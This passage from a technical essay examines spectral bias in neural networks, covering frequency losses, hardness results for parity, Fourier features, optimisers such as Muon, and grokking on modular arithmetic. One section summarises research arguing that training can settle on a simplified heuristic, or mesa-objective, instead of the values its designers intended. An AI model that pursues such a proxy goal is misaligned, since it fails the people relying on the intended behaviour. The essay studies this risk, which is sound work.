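Degeorge and colleagues suggest that a model which concentrates on low frequencies early in training may never fully recover the high ones. They tested a loss that weights frequencies more equally, and compared schedules for combining it with the pixel loss. They measured the results by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. For their smallest model, starting with the frequency loss and switching to the pixel loss gave an FID of 3.95 after 320 passes through the data, compared with 4.11 for the pixel loss alone and 4.30 for the reverse order. The early emphasis therefore matters, but the differences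 were small by the end, and the model trained on the pixel loss alone recovered many of the missing textures as training continued.

This result concerns image frequency, not response frequency, and the loss itself may cause part of the deficit. In natural images, power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power, and a pixel-by-pixel error gives it little weight. The result is therefore a good example of detail that adds little to the loss when omitted and stays omitted, but it is weaker evidence for spectral bias as such. Degeorge and colleagues regard the origin of the deficit as an open question.

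Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied classifiers on images of subjects such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, where the correct label depends mainly on fine patterns. They split each image into frequency components, deleted some, rebuilt the image and trained a network from scratch on the results. A ResNet-50 trained on the unaltered images relied mostly on a few of the lowest-frequency components, which carry background features such as shading.

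When they deleted those components before training, accuracy on new images of the same kind rose by up to 10 per cent. Accuracy rose from 84 to 88 per cent on tissue samples, and by up to 40 per cent on images with artificial fog. Deleting components adds no information, so the fine patterns that produced these gains were also in the original training images. Yet the first network still relied on the weaker cue after 200 passes through the data. Longer training alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem in such a case.

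To explain this, Şirin and colleagues point to a proof about one-layer networks. If a single threshold on some feature separates the classes, every example pushes that feature's weight in the same direction. If the classes alternate along the feature, the pushes partly cancel, and the weight grows more slowly. Alternating classes mean a high response frequency, so a network may learn fine texture slowly for the same reason it learns a high-frequency wave slowly. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they too measure image frequency rather than response frequency.

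The effect also has limits. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, deleting low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6 per cent. On satellite and galaxy images, it lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. DinoV3, a pretrained model with 840 million weights, kept its accuracy on ground types when the first few components were removed, so it did not depend on the shortcut. CLIP, a smaller model trained on pairs of images and text, lost accuracy sharply.

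### Why fitting every example can still give the wrong rule

Xu and colleagues expect networks to generalise poorly on parity, for reasons that have little to do with training time. They trained a network on 200 randomly chosen strings from the 1,024 possible strings of ten symbols, then compared its output on all the strings with the true parity function. Such networks fit their training strings very well, but the spectrum of this network's output differed from that of true parity at almost every frequency.

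Over all 1,024 strings, parity has no low-frequency part. The two answers are equally common, and knowing nine of the ten symbols does not help predict which is right. In a random sample of 200 strings, however, the answer will happen to agree slightly more often than not with, say, the third symbol, and with various pairs and triples of symbols. These accidental agreements are low-frequency structure, and gradient descent fits them first. In general, some combination of the 386 parity functions that involve four symbols or fewer can reproduce all 200 labels exactly without using the true function. Once the network has found such a combination, the residual is zero and further training changes nothing.

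Unlike the delays described so far, this failure is permanent. It arises when several rules fit the data and the bias favors the smoothest one. A narrow exception with only a few examples carries the same risk, since the network may fit those examples and still put the boundary in the wrong place. Parity is an extreme case, though. Xu and colleagues found that in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the real low frequencies are so strong that the accidental ones hardly matter.

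### When the gradient is almost the same for every target

For some rapidly varying targets, the gradient may carry almost no information about the target. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on strings of d zeros and ones, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a fixed, randomly chosen subset of positions was odd or even. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to represent any such rule exactly. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing.

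They traced the failure to the gradient. With a squared-error loss, the gradient at any given setting of the weights has one part that depends only on the network's current output. The other part is the correlation, over all inputs, between the target and the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Only this second part carries information about the target. There are 2 to the power d possible targets, one for each subset, and they are all uncorrelated with one another. The squared correlations of any fixed function with a set of mutually uncorrelated targets, each with a mean square of 1, add up to at most the function's own mean square. If G² is the mean square of the slopes, summed over the weights, then the informative part of the gradient has an average square, over all the targets, of at most

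G² / 2^d.

For d = 30, its typical size is therefore at most about G/33,000, so sampling noise would hide it in a gradient estimated from far fewer than a billion examples. For d = 50, the bound is about G/34,000,000, which is below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for smoothly distributed inputs and targets that oscillate along a single direction. One example is cos(2π w*·x), where x is a vector of d Gaussian numbers and w* is a hidden vector whose direction and length set the direction and frequency of the wave. If the direction is random, the part of the gradient that depends on w* shrinks exponentially as the frequency and the number of dimensions grow together.

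The loss surface shows why. Suppose the learner is a single cosine with an adjustable list w, so that it only has to find w*. When the learner's wave and the target's are both fast, the loss is very nearly 1 − exp(−2π²δ²), where δ is the distance from w to the nearer of w* and −w*. At δ = 0.5 the loss is 0.993, and at δ = 1 it is about three billionths below 1. The surface is therefore almost flat except for narrow dips at the two correct answers, and it has no other local minima. In many dimensions a random starting point almost certainly lies on the flat part, where the slope is too small to guide learning.

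These theorems concern a target drawn at random from a huge family. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that a parity rule fixed and known in advance is not hard to learn, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of a whole string. The evidence also doesn't prove that ordinary training must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) note that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity rule from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The 2018 paper conjectures that carefully chosen starting weights would let gradient descent learn random parities.

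*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the difficulty of learning periodic functions from gradient descent to all efficient algorithms, under standard cryptographic assumptions. These functions are therefore a poor model of human objectives, which people do learn from examples and explanations.

In another experiment, closer to practice, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small pictures, each of a straight line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping downwards was odd or even. A network trained only on the final answer learned more slowly as k grew, until it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. A network also trained on labels for the slope of each line did far better in 2,500 steps. A verdict that depends jointly on many conditions may therefore be very hard to learn from the verdict alone, and much easier when the training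 data also label the conditions.

### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about aligning AI systems with human intentions. They argue that training can produce a simplified version of the behaviour that designers specified, even if the specified behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Their argument rests on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

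A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights. Each example then multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the example's label. After n examples, the total probability of the region around a solution is, up to a common factor and some smaller terms, exp(−F), where

F = n·L + λ log n.

L is the solution's average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. λ measures the solution's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. If many nearby settings work almost as well, the region is broad and λ is low. In a simple statistical model where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters.

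The region with the lower F is the more probable one. Suppose that an exact solution has no excess loss and λ = 50, while a simple stand-in has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10:

| Examples n | F for the simple solution | F for the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 43,000 | 537 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The simple solution is favored until about 43,000 examples, after which its accumulated errors outweigh its simplicity. In general, it is favored while n/log n is below the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 40/0.01 = 4,000. Ignoring a rarer exception adds less loss, so the crossover comes later, at about 527,000 examples for an excess loss of 0.001.

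The trade-off resembles the argument about narrow exceptions, but it goes beyond spectral bias. Complexity here depends on how finely the weights must be tuned, not on how smooth the function is. A recurrent network that computes parity by flipping one stored symbol each time it reads a one might have a low λ, although parity is not a smooth function. The formula also includes the number of examples but not training time. In the fixed-kernel theory, a network that can fit its examples exactly will eventually do so, whereas a Bayesian learner with too few examples favours the less accurate solution however long it computes.

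Networks learn by gradient descent, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it need not find the weights a Bayesian learner would consider most probable. As evidence that gradient descent and Bayesian learning behave alike, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to infer a linear rule from a few examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that generalised, which had the lower estimated λ, and then moved on to a more complex one that memorised. More training steps had the same effect as more examples in the formula. The experiment supports the claim that simple solutions come first, but not the claims that training stays with them or that they are worse.

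### The step from solutions to goals

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the trade-off to human values. Following those values faithfully may require learning many specific rules, edge cases and moral distinctions, while a heuristic that complies on most training inputs may need fewer effective parameters. They regard the theory as a proof of concept that training could find such a heuristic and perhaps keep it.

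This argument is more informative than the frequency measurements about a goal that the system itself pursues. Those measurements concern only input-output functions, whereas two solutions with different λ may differ in their internal workings, where Hubinger and colleagues locate a mesa-objective. But we would still need to know that a system has such an objective and that the exact version of it has a higher λ than the stand-in. The experiment with small transformers measured neither. The difference in λ could be small in a system that already represents the distinction for some other purpose.

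A model may also lose a fine distinction after training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that engineers often shrink a finished model to run it on phones or robots, by deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits, and that this tends to trade accuracy for simplicity. Rounding changes the weights slightly, and in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues such changes damaged the fast waves most. Compression could therefore remove an exception that a system learned in training, though this extrapolates from networks trained on sine waves to far larger models.

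## The case that the bias is a delay that training choices can remove

Narrow exceptions are slow to learn because learning time grows as the square of the frequency. That growth rate comes from a particular setup, a wide ReLU network that receives raw inputs and learns by gradient descent on a squared error. On the view set out here, spectral bias is a property of that setup, and designers who need fine detail can change the inputs, units, loss or optimiser until the delay shrinks or disappears.

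### Giving the network faster inputs

A network can store a photograph by taking a pixel's position as input and returning its colour. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) shows that an ordinary ReLU network trained this way returns a blurred picture. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same coordinates, so the network is slow to learn different colours for them.

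Their remedy is to replace the position v with a list of waves before it reaches the network:

γ(v) = [a₁ cos(2πb₁v), a₁ sin(2πb₁v), …, aₘ cos(2πbₘv), aₘ sin(2πbₘv)].

The designer fixes the frequencies b and the heights a before training, and the rest of the network stays the same. Multiplying the lists for two positions v and v′ entry by entry and adding the products gives a measure of how similar they now look to the network:

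a₁² cos(2πb₁(v − v′)) + … + aₘ² cos(2πbₘ(v − v′)).

This depends only on the distance between the positions. A slow wave has nearly the same value at two neighbouring points, but a fast wave's values there can differ a lot, so including fast waves in the list makes neighbours look less alike.

The kernel formula of Basri and colleagues gives a rough size for the effect. Take two positions 0.01 apart on a line from 0 to 1. If the list contains only the wave with one cycle, the two positions are 3.6 degrees apart on a circle, and gradient descent learns the difference between them about 94 times more slowly than what they share. With sixteen waves of equal height, completing 1 to 16 cycles, the angle grows to about 34 degrees, and gradient descent learns the difference only about 7 times more slowly.

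The same happens to the whole set of eigenvalues. For evenly spaced positions, the eigenvectors are sine waves and the eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the kernel as a function of distance. Adding fast waves to the list increases its bandwidth, which is the spread of its frequencies, and makes the kernel narrower. A narrow kernel, like a narrow gap in a target, contains high and low frequencies in more nearly equal strength, so the eigenvalues fall off more slowly and the network learns high frequencies sooner.

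Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of the pixels of each picture and tested them on the rest. With 256 random frequencies, the squared error on natural photographs was about a quarter of what it was with raw coordinates. On pictures of text, which have sharper edges, it was about a sixteenth. Reconstructions of brain scans and three-dimensional shapes also improved. The width of the distribution from which they drew the frequencies affected the results, while its shape hardly mattered. Replacing ReLU with a sine inside the network serves a similar purpose.

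### When the bandwidth is too high

A network with too much bandwidth fits the training points quickly but returns wrong values between them. Suppose 32 evenly spaced examples come from a cosine wave with one cycle. Cosine waves with 31 and 33 cycles have exactly the same values at those 32 points. An ordinary network has a much larger eigenvalue for the slow wave, so it fits the examples almost entirely with that wave. If the three eigenvalues were equal and all others zero, the fixed-kernel theory implies that the trained network would contain a third of each wave. Its output would be correct at the examples, but halfway between them the two fast waves have the opposite sign to the slow one, so the output there would be minus one third of the correct value.

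Random errors in the examples cause a similar problem, because a kernel with flat eigenvalues fits an isolated wrong value as fast as the pattern around it.

Tancik and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained on 32 points from a curve and tested on the points in between. The more weight they gave to fast waves, the faster the training error fell. The test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, where the heights a decreased with frequency at the same rate as the heights of the waves in the target.

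The designer therefore has to match the bandwidth to the target, and gradient descent does not do this on its own. When Tancik and colleagues trained the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies barely moved from their starting values and the results did not improve. The number of frequencies in a full set also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The method suits inputs with a few meaningful coordinates, such as positions and times, and researchers have also applied it to value functions in reinforcement learning. A customer's message has no such coordinates, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the shop's refund rule.

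### Letting training choose the frequencies

Later methods leave more of the matching to the network. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, start from a bank of random waves at several scales. A cross-attention step weights each group of waves separately for each input and sums the results, so the network can rely on fast waves in one region and slow ones in another. Another adjustable number sets how quickly the waves' heights fall with frequency. They tested the method on a checkerboard and on a pattern in which two sets of ripples meet along a curved line. The error was about 6.4 times lower on the first and 2.3 times lower on the second than for a network with the same bank and no attention. They measured these errors on the training points, so the comparison shows a better fit at those points but not better accuracy between them.

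They also chose frequencies using the output of a half-trained network. After 5,000 passes through data from a sum of three waves, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output, added its most prominent frequencies to the bank, and trained for 5,000 more passes. Halfway between the training points, the error was about 18 times lower than when training continued with the original bank. However, the method adds only frequencies that already show up in the network's output, so it would not find a pattern that the network had missed completely.

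Feng and colleagues also showed that the order of learning depends heavily on the loss. They trained the same network, from the same starting weights, to solve a differential equation whose solution contains waves of frequency 1, 6 and 36. With the squared error between the output and the solution as the loss, the network learned frequency 36 last. With a loss that measures how badly the output violates the equation, it learned frequency 36 first, while the error at frequency 1 stayed large. The equation involves the second derivative of the output, and differentiating a wave twice multiplies its height by the square of its frequency. Squaring the error squares that factor, so an error at frequency 36 counts 36⁴ times, or about 1.7 million times, as much as an equal error at frequency 1.

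This seems to conflict with the trouble other researchers have had solving equations with neural networks. But Feng and colleagues gave their network Fourier features, so its kernel favoured low frequencies less strongly than usual, which may have allowed the loss to reverse the order. The case shows that a designer can counter the kernel by giving the neglected part of the target more weight. A shop could similarly count each mistake about opened software a hundred times.

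### What untrained networks already prefer

Part of the preference for smooth functions exists before training begins. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave small networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured the average frequency. Nearly every ReLU network produced a smooth function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, the average frequency rose steeply with both. Larger weights change a tanh unit from almost a straight line over the range of the inputs to a sharp step, which contains high frequencies.

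The result from Teney and colleagues is compatible with the finding by Rahaman and colleagues that a ReLU network needs larger weights to fit high frequencies. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network roughly multiplies its output by a constant. Every wave becomes taller, but the mix of frequencies, which Teney and colleagues measured, stays about the same.

Other parts of the design matter too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every type of network towards smooth functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of the weights' size. Multiplying signals by one another, as attention does, raised the average frequency. Width made no difference. GPT-2, an early language model, behaved similarly when given random weights. It produced repetitive, easily compressed text, which became less regular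 when Teney and colleagues replaced the standard activation function with tanh or a sine.

They then trained networks on sums of whole numbers to predict a label that depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly in all three cases but generalized to new sums only for the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three, if the input to each unit was multiplied by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for smaller divisors. Some activation functions failed even with the best constant, so matching the average frequency of the target is not enough for a network to generalize.

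This bears on the permanent failure that Xu and colleagues found with parity, where a network fits every training example but learns the wrong rule. A different design learned the right rule from the same kind of data, at least for remainders. The evidence comes mostly from small networks. Large language models usually combine smooth ReLU-like units with layer normalisation and residual connections, all of which favour smooth functions, though their attention layers have the opposite effect.

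### When the data set the order

In very wide and deep networks, the order of learning may depend more on the data than on frequency. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* analyses networks whose width, and then depth, grows without limit, and whose starting weights are scaled so that differences between inputs survive through all the layers. In such a network, the kernel between two inputs becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's final responses to them, which for inputs of moderate size is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network therefore learns first along the principal modes of the data, the patterns in which the examples vary most.

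Low frequencies come first when the principal modes happen to be smooth. To show that they need not be, the paper passes a single number x through many sine units whose frequencies cluster around a value μ with spread σ. The resulting eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the eigenvalues fall steadily as frequency rises, and the usual spectral bias appears. With μ = 10 and σ = 3, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network learns the frequency-10 component of the target long before it learns the target's average level.

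The result is a calculation about an idealised network with a fixed kernel, and it covers bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine but not ReLU. Within those limits, it explains why Fourier features work. It also implies, more generally, that designers should represent the inputs so that the distinctions that matter are among the largest differences between examples. For example, the shop could add a separate field to each message for whether the software was opened. The result does not address whether a network would form such a feature itself.

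### Optimisers that learn components together

The methods so far change the network's input or architecture. Designers can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, has spread quickly because it trains faster than its rivals, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied what it changes besides speed.

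Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, called its singular value. The gradient is also a matrix, and its singular values differ widely. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so it moves the weights furthest along the strongest components. Muon adjusts the step so that its non-zero singular values are all approximately 1.

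The mathematics is simplest for a network with two layers and no activation function, trained on a squared error from very small starting weights. The target is then a matrix, and each of its components has a strength s, its singular value. Gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time proportional to 1/s. In a simplified version of Muon, which computes the adjustment exactly and leaves out momentum, all the components grow together as t², and each reaches its target strength at time √s. If one component has strength 4 and another has strength 0.25, gradient descent needs about 16 times as long for the weak one as for the strong one. Simplified Muon finishes the weak one first, at time 0.5, and the strong one at time 2.

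Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the full version of Muon on handwritten digits. They added a bright pixel to every training image, in a different position for each digit, so that a network could classify the images by the digit or by the pixel. To see which one a network used, they tested it on images whose pixel was in the position for a different digit. With gradient descent on small batches of images, a convolutional network relied almost entirely on the digit for a long time, and at the end of training it still followed the digit more often than the pixel. With Muon, the same network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often than the digit.

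The result depended on how bright the pixel was. When the pixel was dim, gradient descent reached a higher best accuracy on images without it, but Muon overtook gradient descent as the pixel became brighter. A bright pixel is the stronger cue, so gradient descent learns it first and neglects the digit, while Muon learns both at once.

This evidence concerns simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by singular values, rather than frequency itself. A rule based on the pixel is very smooth, because the score for each digit can be the brightness of one point. If smoothness alone decided the order, gradient descent should have favoured the pixel even when it was dim. The strength of each cue in the data appears to have mattered more. Because a rapidly varying pattern can be stronger in the data than a smooth one, an optimiser that ignores strength may still favour some frequencies over others.

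### Evening out the speeds

Another family of optimisers acts on the kernel's eigenvalues directly. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, analyse methods that multiply the gradient by a matrix before each step, to make up for the fact that the output responds more to some changes of the weights than to others. In the fixed-kernel theory, the Levenberg–Marquardt method changes the learning speed of a component with eigenvalue λ from a rate proportional to λ to

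λ / (λ + μ),

where μ is now a positive constant that the designer chooses. As μ approaches zero, this becomes the Gauss–Newton method, and every rate approaches 1.

In the wide network of Basri and colleagues, frequency 20 took nearly 900 times as long to learn as frequency 1. With μ equal to the eigenvalue of frequency 20, the rate is 0.5 for frequency 20 and 0.999 for frequency 1, so frequency 20 takes only about twice as long. In practice, Gauss–Newton has to drop eigenvalues below some cutoff to keep the arithmetic stable, so it never learns the components below that cutoff.

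Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small network fitting a sum of three sine waves. Under Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies shrank at nearly the same rate. Preconditioning helped much less once the network's features began to change and the kernel was no longer nearly constant. Each step also takes a lot of computation, because the method has to solve a large system of equations.

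### Fitting noise and following shortcuts

If spectral bias protects networks from fitting noise, removing it should do some harm, and several of these experiments measured that harm. Rahaman and colleagues showed the protection in their two-digit experiment, where the network learned the digits before the high-frequency noise in the labels. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies by adding up sine waves with adjustable heights. With random weights, its output looked like white noise, and they found it practically useless as a learner.

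Dragutinović and colleagues found that optimisers without the bias can miss a rule that different cases share. They trained a small transformer on sequences that count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The network trained with gradient descent continued these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. Muon's network had learned the different steps more separately across its two attention heads, while gradient descent had concentrated the solution in one head. Jiang and colleagues found that a preconditioned method can also learn faster but generalise less well. When they trained a transformer to add numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock, a form of Gauss–Newton improved on new sums sooner than Adam but stalled at 45 per cent, while Adam reached 100 per cent.

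People who think the bias is adjustable have a good answer to this last result. When Jiang and colleagues started with the preconditioned method and then switched to Adam, the network recovered its full accuracy. On MNIST, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt followed by 20,000 steps of a version of Adam matched or exceeded the accuracy of first-order training alone. Designers can therefore remove the bias early in training, when it causes most of the delay, and bring it back later. These tasks were small, and nobody has shown that the same schedule works for a large language model.

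The protection is also less reliable than the objection assumes. A bias towards simple functions guards against noise that is more complex than the true rule, but it encourages shortcuts that are simpler than the rule. Teney and colleagues showed this with images of a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, both of which predicted the label. They varied the constant that multiplies the signal entering each unit, which sets how complex a function the network tends to learn. At small values, the network relied on the colour. Its accuracy on the digits was highest at an intermediate value and fell at larger ones. The low-frequency shortcuts in the texture images of Şirin and colleagues are a similar case.

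So the right amount of bias depends on the target, and a designer has to find it by testing on data the network has not seen. This works well for a photograph, where fine detail is everywhere and a blurred copy scores badly, but less well for a rare exception. In the shop's case, a network that ignores the exception for opened software is right 99 per cent of the time. If a more flexible network learns the exception but its flexibility also makes it misjudge 2 per cent of ordinary returns, it is right only 98 per cent of the time, and a designer who compares average accuracy will choose the smoother network. Scoring the exceptions separately would avoid this mistake, but the designer would have to know beforehand which exceptions to test.

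## The case that smoothness in the input says little about goals

Every network transforms its inputs, even without Fourier features. Each layer turns its input into new numbers, called a representation, and later layers work only with those. In a network trained on text, the messages about opened and unopened software may have very different representations, although they differ by only two letters. On the third view, frequency in the raw input is therefore the wrong measure of how hard a goal is to learn. The difficulty depends on how far apart the network already places the two cases. An engineer who fine-tunes a pretrained model starts with the distances set by earlier training.

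### Fast along a curve, slow in the plane

Researchers often picture photographs and similar data as lying on a curved surface inside the space of possible inputs. A target can vary quickly along the surface even though a slowly varying function in the surrounding space reproduces it. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this with a curve in the plane, traced by a point that goes once round the origin as z runs from 0 to 1. Its distance from the origin is

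R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz).

The curve is a circle when L = 0 and a flower with L petals otherwise. The network received a point's two coordinates and had to output a sum of ten waves in z, the point's position along the curve. The waves completed between 20 and 200 cycles per circuit. With more petals, the spectral bias was weaker and the error fell faster.

As a simpler example, suppose the target is 1 for points more than one unit from the origin and 0 for nearer points. Along a flower-shaped curve whose 20 petals each cross that distance twice, the target switches 40 times per circuit, but a single circle in the plane separates the two values. If the inputs lay on a circle instead, the network would have to divide the plane into 40 thin wedges to produce the same 40 switches.

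The frequency along the curve depends on the frequency in the plane and on how fast the point moves. On the 20-petal flower, the point moves up to about ten times as fast as on the circle, so the same wave in the plane can oscillate up to about ten times as fast along the curve.

Rahaman and colleagues also trained two networks, identical except for their starting weights, to classify points on a 20-petal flower curve by whether a fast wave in z was above or below 0.5. Both were almost perfect on the curve but gave quite different answers elsewhere in the plane. The training data determined the rule only on the curve, so how either network classified an unusual input depended partly on its starting weights.

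The experimenters chose the flower shape, and other shapes make learning harder. On a tight spiral, points that are far apart along the curve lie close together in the plane, so a network may have to change its answer over a very short distance. The result shows that frequency depends on the space in which one measures it, but not that training will arrange the data in a shape that makes learning easier.

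### A network that builds its own waves

Better evidence on that point comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number P. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. Each number entered the network as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except a single 1. Any two different numbers are equally far apart in this format, so the input does not encode that 57 comes after 56.

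The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly but got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. The first layer turns each number a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are Fourier features that the network made for itself. Later layers combine the features of the two numbers using the identity

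cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,

which gives the waves for a + b. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k. At the correct answer, every cosine is 1.

If the five waves had equal heights, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2. With only the slowest possible wave, k = 1, the two scores would be 1 and 0.998, and a small error could reverse their order. The fast waves separate neighbouring answers, and once the network has them, the rest of the task needs little more than multiplying pairs of features. Deleting the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while deleting nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

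These waves are "fast" only when the numbers are in their usual order. If we relabel every number a as the remainder of 14a after division by 113, no two numbers share a label, because 113 is prime, and all the sums remain correct, but the wave with k = 14 now has k = 1. The network's input format treats both labellings alike, so it gives the network no reason to prefer slow waves.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how frequencies compete within each hidden unit of a two-layer network. The frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned starting phase comes to dominate the unit. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency a unit learns, rather than a fixed order from low to high.

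Modular multiplication shows the dependence on labels more clearly. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. With P = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, up to a multiple of 7. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. In the paper's analysis, which orders the numbers by exponent, the network's features again consist of a few clean waves.

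The results so far come from networks that receive numbers as symbols, but *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar solution in an image generator. The generator encoded its input pictures as periodic features and combined those features with the same kind of trigonometric identity.

The fixed-kernel theory doesn't cover this behaviour. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a network with a fixed kernel that treats all labellings alike cannot generalise on modular addition unless it sees at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. When the kernel can change, two-layer networks with small weights can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as the modulus P grows. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training examples, and then it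 changed drastically. The rates calculated for very wide networks may therefore describe the memorising stage and be of little use for predicting what follows.

Even so, the change is not automatic. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised only with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, or another form of regularisation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that although waves can represent modular addition, training won't necessarily find them. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training need not settle on a single frequency in the smallest case, a network with one hidden unit.

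### What later training inherits

The argument about goals also needs evidence that a network can carry features it built for one task into another. Zhou, Fu and colleagues provide an example in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 per cent of new sums right. The same network trained from random starting weights got only 94.44 per cent right, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

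The difference lay largely in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word or numeral. Pretraining on ordinary text had given the numerals' embeddings strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one of period 10 helps identify the last digit. The network trained from scratch had no such waves.

Zhou and colleagues filtered slow and fast waves out of the fine-tuned model's internal signals. The slow waves placed the answer roughly, and the fast ones picked the exact number from those nearby. Accuracy fell to 27 per cent without the fast waves and to 6 per cent without the slow ones. For 15 + 93, the slow waves point to numbers around 108. The period-2 wave then rules out 107 and 109, which are close to 108 in size but opposite to it on that wave.

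They then trained a much smaller version, GPT-2-small, on the same sums. Trained from scratch, it reached 53.95 per cent accuracy. With the pretrained embeddings held fixed and every other weight started at random, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs and learned much faster. The sums were the same in both cases, so no frequency calculated from them alone could have predicted the difference.

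### Rare exceptions and constant oscillation

A second weakness in the argument from input frequency is that it can treat a rule with one sharp exception like a rule that changes everywhere. Average sensitivity separates the two when the input is a string of symbols. For a rule f on strings of n bits, it is

AS(f) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σₓ (number of bits in x whose change would alter f(x)),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ strings. With ten bits there are 1,024 strings and 10,240 possible single-bit changes, counting each string separately.

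| Rule | Changes that alter the answer | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The number of ones is even | 10,240 | 10 |
| The first bit is 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| All ten bits are 1 | 20 | 0.02 |

For the last rule, the string of ten ones contributes ten of the twenty changes, since flipping any bit changes the answer. Each of the ten strings with a single zero contributes one more. For every other string, no single flip changes the answer. By this measure the rule is much smoother than one that just copies a bit, even though it is as sensitive as parity at the one input where the answer is yes.

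Writing the all-ones rule as a sum of parity waves, with yes as −1 and no as 1, shows the same thing. Apart from its constant part, the rule contains waves of every frequency at equal height, as a narrow spike does, but each is tiny. The constant part accounts for 99.6 per cent of the function's mean square. A single ReLU unit can compute the rule exactly by adding up the ten bits, subtracting 9 and replacing a negative result with zero, which gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. Parity, computed from the same sum, has to switch its answer ten times as the sum goes from 0 to 10.

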